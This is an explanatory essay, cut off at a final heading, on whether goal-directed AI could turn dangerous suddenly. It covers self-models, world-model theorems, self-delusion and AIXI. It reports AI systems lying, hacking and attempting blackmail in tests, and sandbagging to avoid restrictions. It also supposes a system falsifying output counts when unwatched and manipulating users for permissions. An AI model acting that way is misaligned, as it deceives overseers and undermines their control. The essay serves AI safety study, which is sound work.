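# Could a Goal-Directed AI Become Dangerous Suddenly? Self-Models, the Boundary with the World, and Access to Data

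## What the question is and the terms it needs

People increasingly give artificial intelligence (AI) systems a goal and leave them to plan, use software tools and finish long tasks alone. AI safety researchers worry that such a system could escape human control. Part of the disagreement is about whether people would see the danger build up or have little warning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think there could be little warning. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a feedback loop in which an AI builds a smarter AI, which then builds one smarter still. This could pass a threshold after which progress is much faster. They add that any of a dozen unknown factors might be what one laboratory's system needs to pull ahead of the rest.

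The other side replies that a system would need more than a goal to act in the world. It would first have to model itself, distinguish its own actions from everything else that happens, and gain live access to machines, money or people. Each step would take work, and people would notice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the point about access in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them "as quickly as possible" would never get a more important job.

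That argument works well against systems that take orders too literally, but less well against a system that behaves properly in small jobs and differently once it has power, a possibility researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that defenders can inspect a system's internals. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would act on what they saw. Their page *Will there be warning shots?* lists AI systems that lied, hacked their way through a security challenge and attempted blackmail in laboratory tests. They recall that around 2010, some people argued that seeing an AI lie to its creators would be enough to make the world take notice.

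The case that a goal-directed AI could be dangerous does not depend on it becoming dangerous suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares state that their argument does not rely on thresholds. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also does not treat a discontinuous jump as essential. Suddenness affects how much time people have to notice a problem and fix it.

### The ingredients, in one factory

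Suppose a company makes water pumps, and a manager tells an AI system to raise the factory's output.

A *goal-directed system* chooses actions because of the outcomes they lead to, across many situations. In a factory, such a system would reroute work if a conveyor broke and look for another supplier if one went bankrupt. A simple controller that speeds up the line whenever parts pile up lacks this flexibility, and would keep doing so even if the warehouse were full. Writing a good plan is not enough either, since Carlsmith excludes a system that only generates plans, unless it does so to select outputs that promote its objectives.

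A *world model* is information inside the system that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from different actions. With one, the factory system can compare a faster line with an extra night shift before anyone tries either. Without one, it can repeat whatever went along with high output in the past, but it will discover that the faster line burns out the motors by burning out the motors. (A theorem connects competence at a wide range of goals with having such a model.)

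A *self-model* is information inside the system about its own actions, outputs, internal states, abilities or circumstances. A factory system without one might predict pumps, machines and suppliers very well and recommend excellent line speeds, but it could not predict what would happen to the factory's output if the manager switched the system off.

Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* defines a system as self-unaware if its world model does not specially flag the system, any part of it or any of its consequences. By this standard, a traditional game-playing agent is already self-aware because it represents its actions as its own. This is a low bar, since such an agent may have no representation of the computer it runs on or the people who can turn that computer off. An argument that a dangerous system "needs a self-model" therefore has to specify what the model must cover.

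The *agent-environment boundary* separates what a system produces itself from what comes from outside it. Suppose output rises by 4% in a week when the system speeds up the production line and a more experienced crew also starts work. A system with no such boundary cannot work out how much of the rise it caused. It might also mistake one of its own old messages in the factory log for an order from the manager.

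Theorists often get this boundary for free. In the standard mathematical picture, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out in order to criticise, an agent and an environment take turns. If $h_{t-1}$ is the history of actions, observations and rewards so far, then

$$a_t = \pi(h_{t-1}), \qquad (o_t, r_t) = \mu(h_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The agent $\pi$ picks the next action $a_t$, and the environment $\mu$ returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Nothing else passes between them. AIXI, an idealised agent of this kind, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself. The agent and its world are therefore different kinds of thing, and the boundary between them is clear. The factory system has no such clear boundary, because it runs on a server in the same building as the pumps and shares their power supply.

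*World access* means the channels by which a system receives current information and affects things: sensors, live data, tools, memory and continued learning. On an isolated computer, the factory system could not add any pumps, however good its plan, unless a person read the plan and carried it out. With a live production count and control of the line speed, it can set a speed, read the result and adjust, which engineers call a closed loop.

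*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides access into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in a system's environment for affecting the world, and permissions are the system's authorisations to use them. For example, if an AI is connected to an ordering system, the ordering system is an affordance, and authorisation to spend up to $50,000 without asking is a permission.

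### How developers make a model

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a set of simple, connected computing units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the units, which researchers call weights.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of developing an AI model. In *pretraining*, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

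*Post-training* then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized ones less likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check of whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct.

A *policy*, written $\pi$ in the formula above, is the rule that determines what a system does next based on what it has seen. The factory system's policy turns recent sensor readings into line speeds. Every system that acts has a policy, including the crude controller that overfills the warehouse, so having one does not make a system goal-directed.

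A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Researchers can give the same test to a series of checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and other components. A developer can therefore change what a system can do without modifying the model's weights.

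### What "sudden" can mean

The debate runs together three kinds of jump, and evidence about one often says little about another.

An ability can appear suddenly *during training*. At one checkpoint the factory model fails to schedule three production lines together, and a few thousand training steps later it succeeds. Only the developer can see this, and only if it tests the intermediate checkpoints for that ability. If the developer catches the jump during training, no one else need be surprised by it.

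Outsiders usually see a change *from one released model to the next*. Releases come months apart, so steady progress inside a company can look like a leap to its customers. The essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives coding as an example. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, was somewhat useful, and the essay credits Opus 4.5, released nine months later, with revolutionising programming.

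The essay's chess example shows how this can happen even when improvement is steady. Chess engines improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into expected results. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 380 points. At 50 points a year, that lead shrinks to an even match in under eight years.

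The same essay borrows a comparison with horses from Andy Jones. Engines improved for two centuries, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. This is good evidence that effects can bunch together when a technology overtakes its rival, but weak evidence that they arrive without warning, since the horses took twenty years to disappear and anyone could have plotted the chess ratings.

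Finally, danger can rise *the moment someone gives a finished model a new permission*. For example, a manager might let the factory system, which could previously only make recommendations, place orders and set line speeds. The model's weights and abilities stay the same, but its power over the factory changes within a minute. Test scores would not show this jump, though in principle it is the easiest kind to see, because a person makes the change and can record it. However, Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions.

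An AI's behavior can also change while its abilities and permissions stay the same. Suppose the factory system could always have falsified the production count, but starts doing so only in the week the inspector stops visiting. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pattern in experiments where models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Such a change differs from the "sharp left turn", the hypothesis that abilities leap ahead and good values fail to keep up.

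### Earlier lists of requirements

Carlsmith's report names three properties of the systems most worth worrying about.

*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans in this sense, unlike a thermostat or a forest fire. *Strategic awareness* requires the planner's models to give a reasonably accurate picture of what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could use these models to predict, as well as a human could, things like what would happen if it resisted being shut down. AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers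 only the board.

The factory system might plan well and still lack strategic awareness if it models machines and orders but nothing about managers or off switches. Strategic awareness therefore includes much of what a self-model contains. Carlsmith deliberately leaves world access off the list. He does not assume any particular opportunities for action, and he allows that a system that only answers questions can be an agent. His account also does not require self-modification or learning during use.

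Carlsmith considers the capability threshold closer to necessary than to sufficient for risk, and doubts that any threshold is both. The three properties together form only the first of the argument's six premises. The others concern the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of giving them safe objectives, and whether their pursuit of power would grow to the point of disempowering humanity. Carlsmith initially estimated a chance of about 5% that all six premises would hold and lead to existential catastrophe by 2070, and raised the estimate to above 10% in 2022.

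Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher whose 2020 analysis Carlsmith considers the closest to his own, breaks goal-directed agency into six traits:

1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
2. Planning: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
3. Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
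4. Scale: its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future.
5. Coherence: its parts work together towards the plan it judges best.
6. Flexibility: it adapts the plan as circumstances change.

Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo does not claim that the list is complete. The list is useful because a system can score high on one trait and low on another. The factory system might be very good at planning this week's shifts but have no goals concerning anything outside the factory. Its goal would then be too narrow for political influence or a second factory to help much. The content of the goal also matters, since a highly agentic system whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek power.

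Ngo argues that an intelligent system will be agentic only if training selects for agency. If so, a model that learned only from third-person data could understand the world deeply without including itself in its picture of the world. That would support the view that AI would become dangerous in visible steps, since developers choose what to train for. But Ngo also gives reasons why they might choose agency. Open-ended tasks reward systems that think about long-term effects, and businesses will pay for systems that work out how to reach a goal without detailed instructions.

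Neither account requires consciousness. Ngo's "self-awareness" refers to the system's understanding of its place in the world, and Carlsmith requires only that a system come close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. Bengio and colleagues also say that consciousness isn't required for the capabilities they list as relevant to loss of control, which they define by observable outputs and effects. But they do count access to the world, as part of the deployment environment, among the things a catastrophe needs, along with capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully.

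Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, drew eight properties from published threat models: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training data but is wrong in new situations), persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by unintended shortcuts), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. They assessed 19 studies of models up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than a probability. They graded each property separately and did not model how the properties combine, so a low grade for one property cannot show how far a system is from having all eight.

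## What a goal-directed system must know about the world

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable system needs a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* that the world is its own best model. Older AI programs worked from descriptions of the world that engineers had written into them. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) recount that Brooks considered such descriptions ineffective and unnecessary. A robot could instead keep looking at its surroundings and react to what it saw. On this view, the factory system could watch the motor temperature and slow down when it rose, without having to predict that a faster line burns out the motors.

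Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had claimed the opposite in 1970, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity where it should be, such as a thermostat. Their proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as a model. But a rule that prescribes the same action in every state would also qualify, so a valve welded open could count as a model of the pipes.

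Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They prove that whenever a system regulates successfully, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs that it updates from its sensors. These beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices and may be trivial. This broader definition accounts for the many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks without any apparent model, but it also means that the repaired theorem cannot be used to distinguish a thermostat from a planner.

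### The theorem

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, start from competence at many goals instead of success at one.

Their environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. If the factory's line is running normally and raising the speed jams it 30% of the time, then $P_{ss'}(a) = 0.3$ for that state, action and outcome. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of all these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be. Many people use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and even action policies.

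A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each requiring the agent to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. The *goal depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

The *failure rate* $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal of depth $n$ or less,

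$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\, P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ has to succeed at least 72% of the time. Because the standard is relative to the best possible robot, a goal that no robot could reliably achieve does not count against this one.

Let $p$ be any one of the true transition probabilities and $\hat{p}$ the estimate of it. The theorem states that the policy of any such agent, for $n > 1$, determines estimates that satisfy

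$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

An outsider can compute the estimates by giving the agent goals and recording its first action for each one, without seeing inside the agent or knowing how it was trained.

### How either-or goals expose what an agent knows

Suppose an inspector wants to find out what the factory system knows about jams. The inspector gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then raise the speed from normal running in 50 separate trials with at most $k$ jams in total, or press a red button and do the same with more than $k$ jams. Pressing a button commits the system to one alternative before the first trial.

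If the true chance of a jam is 0.3, then 15 jams is the typical result. A competent system presses red when $k = 2$ and green when $k = 40$. The inspector repeats the question for each value of $k$ and notes where the system switches from red to green. A perfect system switches at about 15, and dividing 15 by 50 recovers the probability of 0.3. An imperfect system may switch too early or too late, but only within limits, because pressing the wrong button when one alternative is much more likely would reduce its success by more than $\delta$ allows.

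The formula follows from this procedure. Let $N$ be the number of trials and $k^*$ the switching point, with $p$ as before. An inequality due to Chebyshev, which limits how much probability can lie far from the average, gives

$$|k^* - Np| \le \sqrt{\frac{Np(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Dividing by $N$ turns this into a limit on the error of the estimate $k^*/N$. Each trial contains two sub-goals, first to return to normal running and raise the speed, and second to obtain the outcome. The button adds one more sub-goal, so $n = 2N + 1$. Substituting $N = (n-1)/2$ gives the theorem's bound.

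The early commitment also makes Brooks's strategy fail here. Watching the line closely doesn't help if the system has to choose a button before anything has jammed. Many real tasks let a system try something, look at the result and correct itself, so it can manage with less foresight.

### What the numbers imply about gradual learning

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound works out as follows.

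| Goal depth $n$ | Trials in the either-or goal | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 |
| 1001 | 500 | 0.024 |

At depth 11, the recovered probability could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, which is too wide a range to be very informative, but at depth 1001 it must lie between 0.476 and 0.524. Even agents that do badly at long goals must be accurate. With $\delta = 0.9$, the error bound at depth 1001 is still about 0.07.

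The bound is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ at depth 101 could be wrong by 0.015, more than the probability itself. Such a factory system could treat a motor fire with a 1% chance of happening as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard.

It is tempting to read the table as a learning curve, in which knowledge builds up smoothly and observers can follow it. But training time does not appear in the formula. The formula connects what an agent can do with what its policy must contain at one moment. If a system went from depth 11 to depth 1001 in a week of training, the accuracy that the theorem guarantees would leap in the same week. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, remark that failure rates often fall in leaps, though they cite earlier work for this and do not measure it themselves. (Measurements of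 jumps during training are a separate body of evidence.)

The bound also gives only the minimum that an agent must know about the world. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could have an excellent world model but plan badly with it, so its performance would understate its knowledge. Better planning could then produce a jump in ability with no new knowledge of the world.

The theorem does rule out an agent that is reliable across the whole range of long goals but ignorant of how its environment works. This offers gradualists some reassurance, because the knowledge has to come from somewhere and acquiring it may take time. The reassurance is limited because people don't routinely measure that knowledge as it accumulates.

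### Agents that need no world model

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

A goal-directed system only has to know which action is best. A controller that picks the line speed most likely to meet this minute's target needs a ranking of speeds, and many different sets of probabilities give the same ranking. If every speed is equally likely to meet the target, every choice is optimal whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%, and an outsider can't learn that chance by watching which speed the controller picks. Brooks's reactive machines may therefore be able to choose well without knowing these probabilities.

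Harwood and colleagues study an agent that pursues a single fixed objective, possibly over a long period. If an observer initially knows nothing about how an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions works, learning the best policy for one reward function provides exactly $S \log_2 A$ bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities. So a long horizon is not enough to force an agent to have a complete world model; the agent must also be able to pursue many different goals.

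A narrow system could be very good at its one job, and do damage while doing it, with very little information about anything else. The theorem concerns flexible systems like the one in the factory example, which can find another supplier when one goes bankrupt.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience from random actions, with ten agents for each amount. They then gave the agents either-or goals of increasing depth and used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

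Every agent failed completely at some goals ($\delta = 1$), which violates the theorem's assumptions and makes its guarantee empty, but the method still worked. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. Agents with only 500 steps improved much less, from 0.171 to 0.155, because deeper goals cannot extract knowledge an agent never acquired. Across agents with different amounts of experience, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. The theorem's bound shrinks with depth at the same rate.

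However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether a model can be recovered from choices, but it doesn't show whether an agent built without a model would develop one.

### Weaker assumptions, patchier knowledge

The original theorem requires an agent that sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions, but doing so involves a tradeoff.

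For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half. A system that chose between the green and red buttons by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

The result for partial observation holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because Cifuentes still defines the goals in terms of the true states. After the first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, because an agent that sees every state as the same can then be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

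*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gets further by asking agents to bet on future observations. A simple bet for or against an event shows only whether the agent's policy treats it as more or less likely than not. Having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds recovers the actual probability. Nayebi also proves that when two pasts look the same now but call for opposite confident bets, an agent with a low enough average failure rate must remember what distinguishes them. For example, a motor may read 60 °C both after a repair and shortly before it fails, so a system must keep track of which it is to bet well on the next hour.

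Demanding one failure rate for all goals is also unrealistic. Lu and colleagues prove that for an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state, no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth. They instead certify individual transitions on which the agent performs well. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when asked to fetch a pen and write on paper at uncertified ones. Certification starts from the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, so it suits a simulator better than an unfamiliar world. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach the compatible conclusion that agents that follow instructions in language must have partial models, covering the situations in which their actions work.

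A system may know one area very well and another not at all. Someone who tests a factory system on shift planning learns little about how well it would handle suppliers.

### From a few simple tasks to many new ones

Richens and colleagues suggest that by learning certain simple tasks, an agent could gain enough knowledge of the world to do tasks nobody trained it for. This matters for the question of suddenness, and they offer it as a possible explanation of why large AI models acquire unexpected abilities. Their reasoning is that although the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth $n$, the proof uses only a small set of simple either-or goals, and the model recovered from them is in principle enough to plan for any well-defined objective.

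Gradual learning could lead to new abilities in this way. The factory system might spend months getting better at answering questions about jams, deliveries and motor temperatures. None of these tasks involves running the plant on half its usual power, but the system might learn enough from them together to work out how to do it. The new ability could then appear without any training for it, and a developer who tested only the trained tasks would miss it.

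The set of simple tasks is smaller than the alternatives, but still large. According to Nayebi, it grows in proportion to $n$, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, so asking about 50 values of $k$ for each would take around 100,000 questions. Cifuentes shows that simpler goals, each with just two alternatives, are enough. This makes the tasks less complex, but the real world still has a large number of states.

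But Richens and colleagues also conclude that if general competence requires an accurate model, training a general agent is at least as hard as learning how the world works. Where a domain is too complicated to model in advance, an agent will have to learn by interacting with it, only as fast as the domain allows. If a new lubricant takes three weeks to show its effect in a factory, an AI will also have to wait three weeks to see it. This limits how quickly a system could become reliable in an unfamiliar domain, but not how quickly it could find new uses for what it had already learned.

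### What the theorem leaves out

Richens and colleagues prove that a policy contains information about the world, but they say explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses the information to plan. An enormous lookup table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. The inspector could recover accurate probabilities from its answers even though nothing in the table makes a prediction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which does not establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

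That earlier theorem concerns agents that adapt when the environment itself changes, and these agents need more knowledge. Suppose motors in the factory tend to run hot and vibrate at the same time. A system can predict both accurately without knowing which causes the other. That is enough to pursue new goals in the same factory, but not to predict what happens to the vibration after someone installs a cooling fan. A system that is competent at every goal in its usual setting may therefore be much less competent outside it.

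The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes environments where something irreversible can happen, such as the factory burning down or the manager switching the system off for good. Such events matter most in arguments about dangerous AI.

The theorem also doesn't require the agent to model anything about itself beyond the consequences of its actions. In the standard setup, where an agent and an environment take turns, the agent is not part of the states it has to predict. Nayebi's version explicitly states the general principle that a competent agent must make only the distinctions that its tasks test. A factory system could contain complete information about pumps and motors but none about the server it runs on, unless some of its goals depended on that server.

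## How a system tells its own actions from the rest of the world

A system that knows a lot about the world can still go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog.

### The prize and the frog

An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trains on records of many such rounds. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

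Let $\Theta$ be the box with the prize and $A$ the box that someone opens. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. When the model only watches an expert, its predictions are as good as possible. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right.

Now suppose the developers let the model play. It samples an action from its own predictions about the expert, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks box 1. If it then updates as it did when watching, by conditioning on the action, Bayes' rule gives

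$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The 1 is the probability that the *expert* would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The model is now certain of a prize, although the true chance is 1/2, and it would have been just as certain if the coin had sent it to box 2.

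The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, which statisticians write as $do(A=1)$. This means that the action came from outside the process that produced the records. The model picks box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is, so

$$P(\Theta=1 \mid do(A=1)) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12,$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(A=1)) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

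The two calculations also give different results when box 1 turns out to contain the frog. Under the intervening model, the prize must then be in box 2. Under the conditioning model, the choice of box 1 had already ruled out box 2, and the frog now rules out box 1, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system cannot learn about the world from its own actions, only from their effects.

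The error is less obvious when the expert is fallible. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses, which ought to count against machine 3. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best becomes

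$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac13.$$

So the loss raised the model's confidence in machine 3 from 20% to 33%. Treating the choice as an intervention would have lowered it to about 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays for each method. The conditioning model settled on the wrong machine in two of its runs, and in one of those it played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times. The model that treated its choices as interventions ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

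A language model can make the same mistake because it reads its own earlier words along with everyone else's. Suppose the factory system has learned from maintenance logs in which technicians wrote "bearing worn" after looking at the bearing. It writes "bearing worn" as a plausible next entry without inspecting the bearing, then reads that entry and orders a new one. If the developer later trains the next version on that log, the false entry becomes part of the evidence that version learns from.

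### When the mistake does not arise

If the model can see where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because its choice no longer seems to reveal anything about the prize's location. The error also disappears if no hidden factor affects both the expert's choices and the outcomes. If observations reveal almost everything the expert knew, the error is too small to matter. For example, a factory system with a live vibration reading from the bearing has little need for the log.

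To get the right answer, a system has to know what causes what, as well as which actions are its own. Suppose a generous host waits for the player to choose a box and then puts the prize in it. The choice determines where the prize is, so the player is right to be certain that the chosen box contains it.

More records of the expert do not help either, because the same hidden cause affects all of them. Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training. The model takes its own action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done at that point. Training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the expert's action, whichever action the model took. During this training, the model's own actions carry no information about the hidden fact, so the model learns not to treat them as evidence of it.

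This requires an expert who can be queried during training, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to learn the same thing from recordings alone. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), later methods do so by assuming something about what is hidden, for example that it stays fixed throughout an episode. The method in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) instead detects when the expert had information that the model lacks. It was tested on a simulated frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew about the patch, but it was visible to the model only half the time. A plain imitator would learn to cross at random when the patch was not visible. With the detection method, the model took a safe route instead.

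*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) points out that a model can first learn the structure of a task, such as the rules of a game, from plentiful records, and then lose the delusion with a little training on the right data. Learning the structure takes most of the data. Language models also go through pretraining and then post-training, so a good predictor might need only a short final stage to become much better at acting. The improvement would look abrupt to anyone who tested the model only on acting.

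### Three things a system can model

The model in the box game learned to predict an expert and the world together, but the developers used it as though it described only the world. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model that are easy to confuse in this way.

| Model of | What it predicts | Factory example |
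|---|---|---|
| The environment | Observations, given any sequence of actions | How hot the motors get if the line runs at full speed for a week |
| The agent | Actions, given any sequence of observations | What speed the system sets if a motor reaches 80 °C |
| The two together | The actions and observations that actually occur | Next week's log of speeds and temperatures |

An agent model counts as a self-model if the agent in question is the one that has it.

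Each kind of model has to store different information about the past. Baltieri and colleagues treat two histories as the same *state* if they lead to the same predictions, and count how many states each model needs. Their example is a hidden switch that is either 0 or 1. One action resets the switch to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other leaves it unchanged. After each action, a sensor reports the switch's position but is sometimes wrong.

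Suppose the sensor is wrong 20% of the time. If it reads 1 after a reset, the probability that the switch is at 1 is 80%. If the system holds and the sensor reads 1 again, the probability rises to 94%, and after another hold and another 1 it reaches 98.5%. Further holds can bring the probability ever closer to 100% without reaching it. An environment model has to cover every possible sequence of actions, including any number of holds in a row, so it needs infinitely many states.

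The switch can be connected to a simple controller that resets, holds once, sometimes holds once more, and then resets again. Because the controller never holds more than twice in a row, most of those probabilities never come up. A model of the controller and switch together needs only five states to predict their behavior as well as possible. Baltieri and colleagues also build an environment model that covers only the actions this controller would take. It has six states, five for ordinary situations and one for anything the controller never does. Ten holds in a row lead to that last state, for which the model gives no forecast.

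A compact model can therefore predict a system's usual behaviour perfectly without containing any information about what other actions would do. Suppose the factory system has spent years watching a cautious manager who stops the line every evening. It may forecast each day's output very well, but that accuracy is no reason to trust its forecast for a line that runs all night. The theorem connecting competence with world models does not show that such a system can predict the effects of other actions, because the theorem applies to agents that succeed at many different goals and so have to choose among many courses of action.

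This failure has a different cause from the one in the box game. The controller's records leave out long holds, and a few experiments with long holds would supply the missing data. The expert's records already include both boxes many times, but a hidden cause makes them misleading about anyone else's choices.

### An agent that thinks it is outside the world

AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, never makes the mistake in the box game. Marcus Hutter's definition shows why:

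$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment. Run on the computer $U$, it takes the actions $a$ as input and produces the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. A program of length $\ell(q)$ gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. AIXI discards programs that don't match what it has already observed. It then adds up the rewards from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$, averages over what the environment might do, and picks the best action at every step.

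AIXI's actions are inputs to $q$, so $q$ doesn't have to model why AIXI chose them, and choosing an action is never evidence for one program over another. Ortega and colleagues note that standard control theory and reinforcement learning also keep the agent outside the probabilistic model, which automatically makes their calculation correct.

But this also means that no program on AIXI's list contains AIXI. AIXI can consider a world where the screen goes dark after an anvil falls, but not one where the anvil smashes the computer that is choosing its actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Anvil Problem*, predicted that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". According to *The Problem with AIXI*, even if AIXI could observe the hardware that stores its memories, it would remain confident that damage to its body can never corrupt those memories.

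According to *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter's answer is to have a person watch AIXI and reduce its reward when it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI could then learn to leave anvils alone without understanding why. This would work for dangers that the trainer recognises in time, but a factory system trained by penalties never to touch the server's power cable might still test the sprinklers in the server room.

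### Agents that are part of the world

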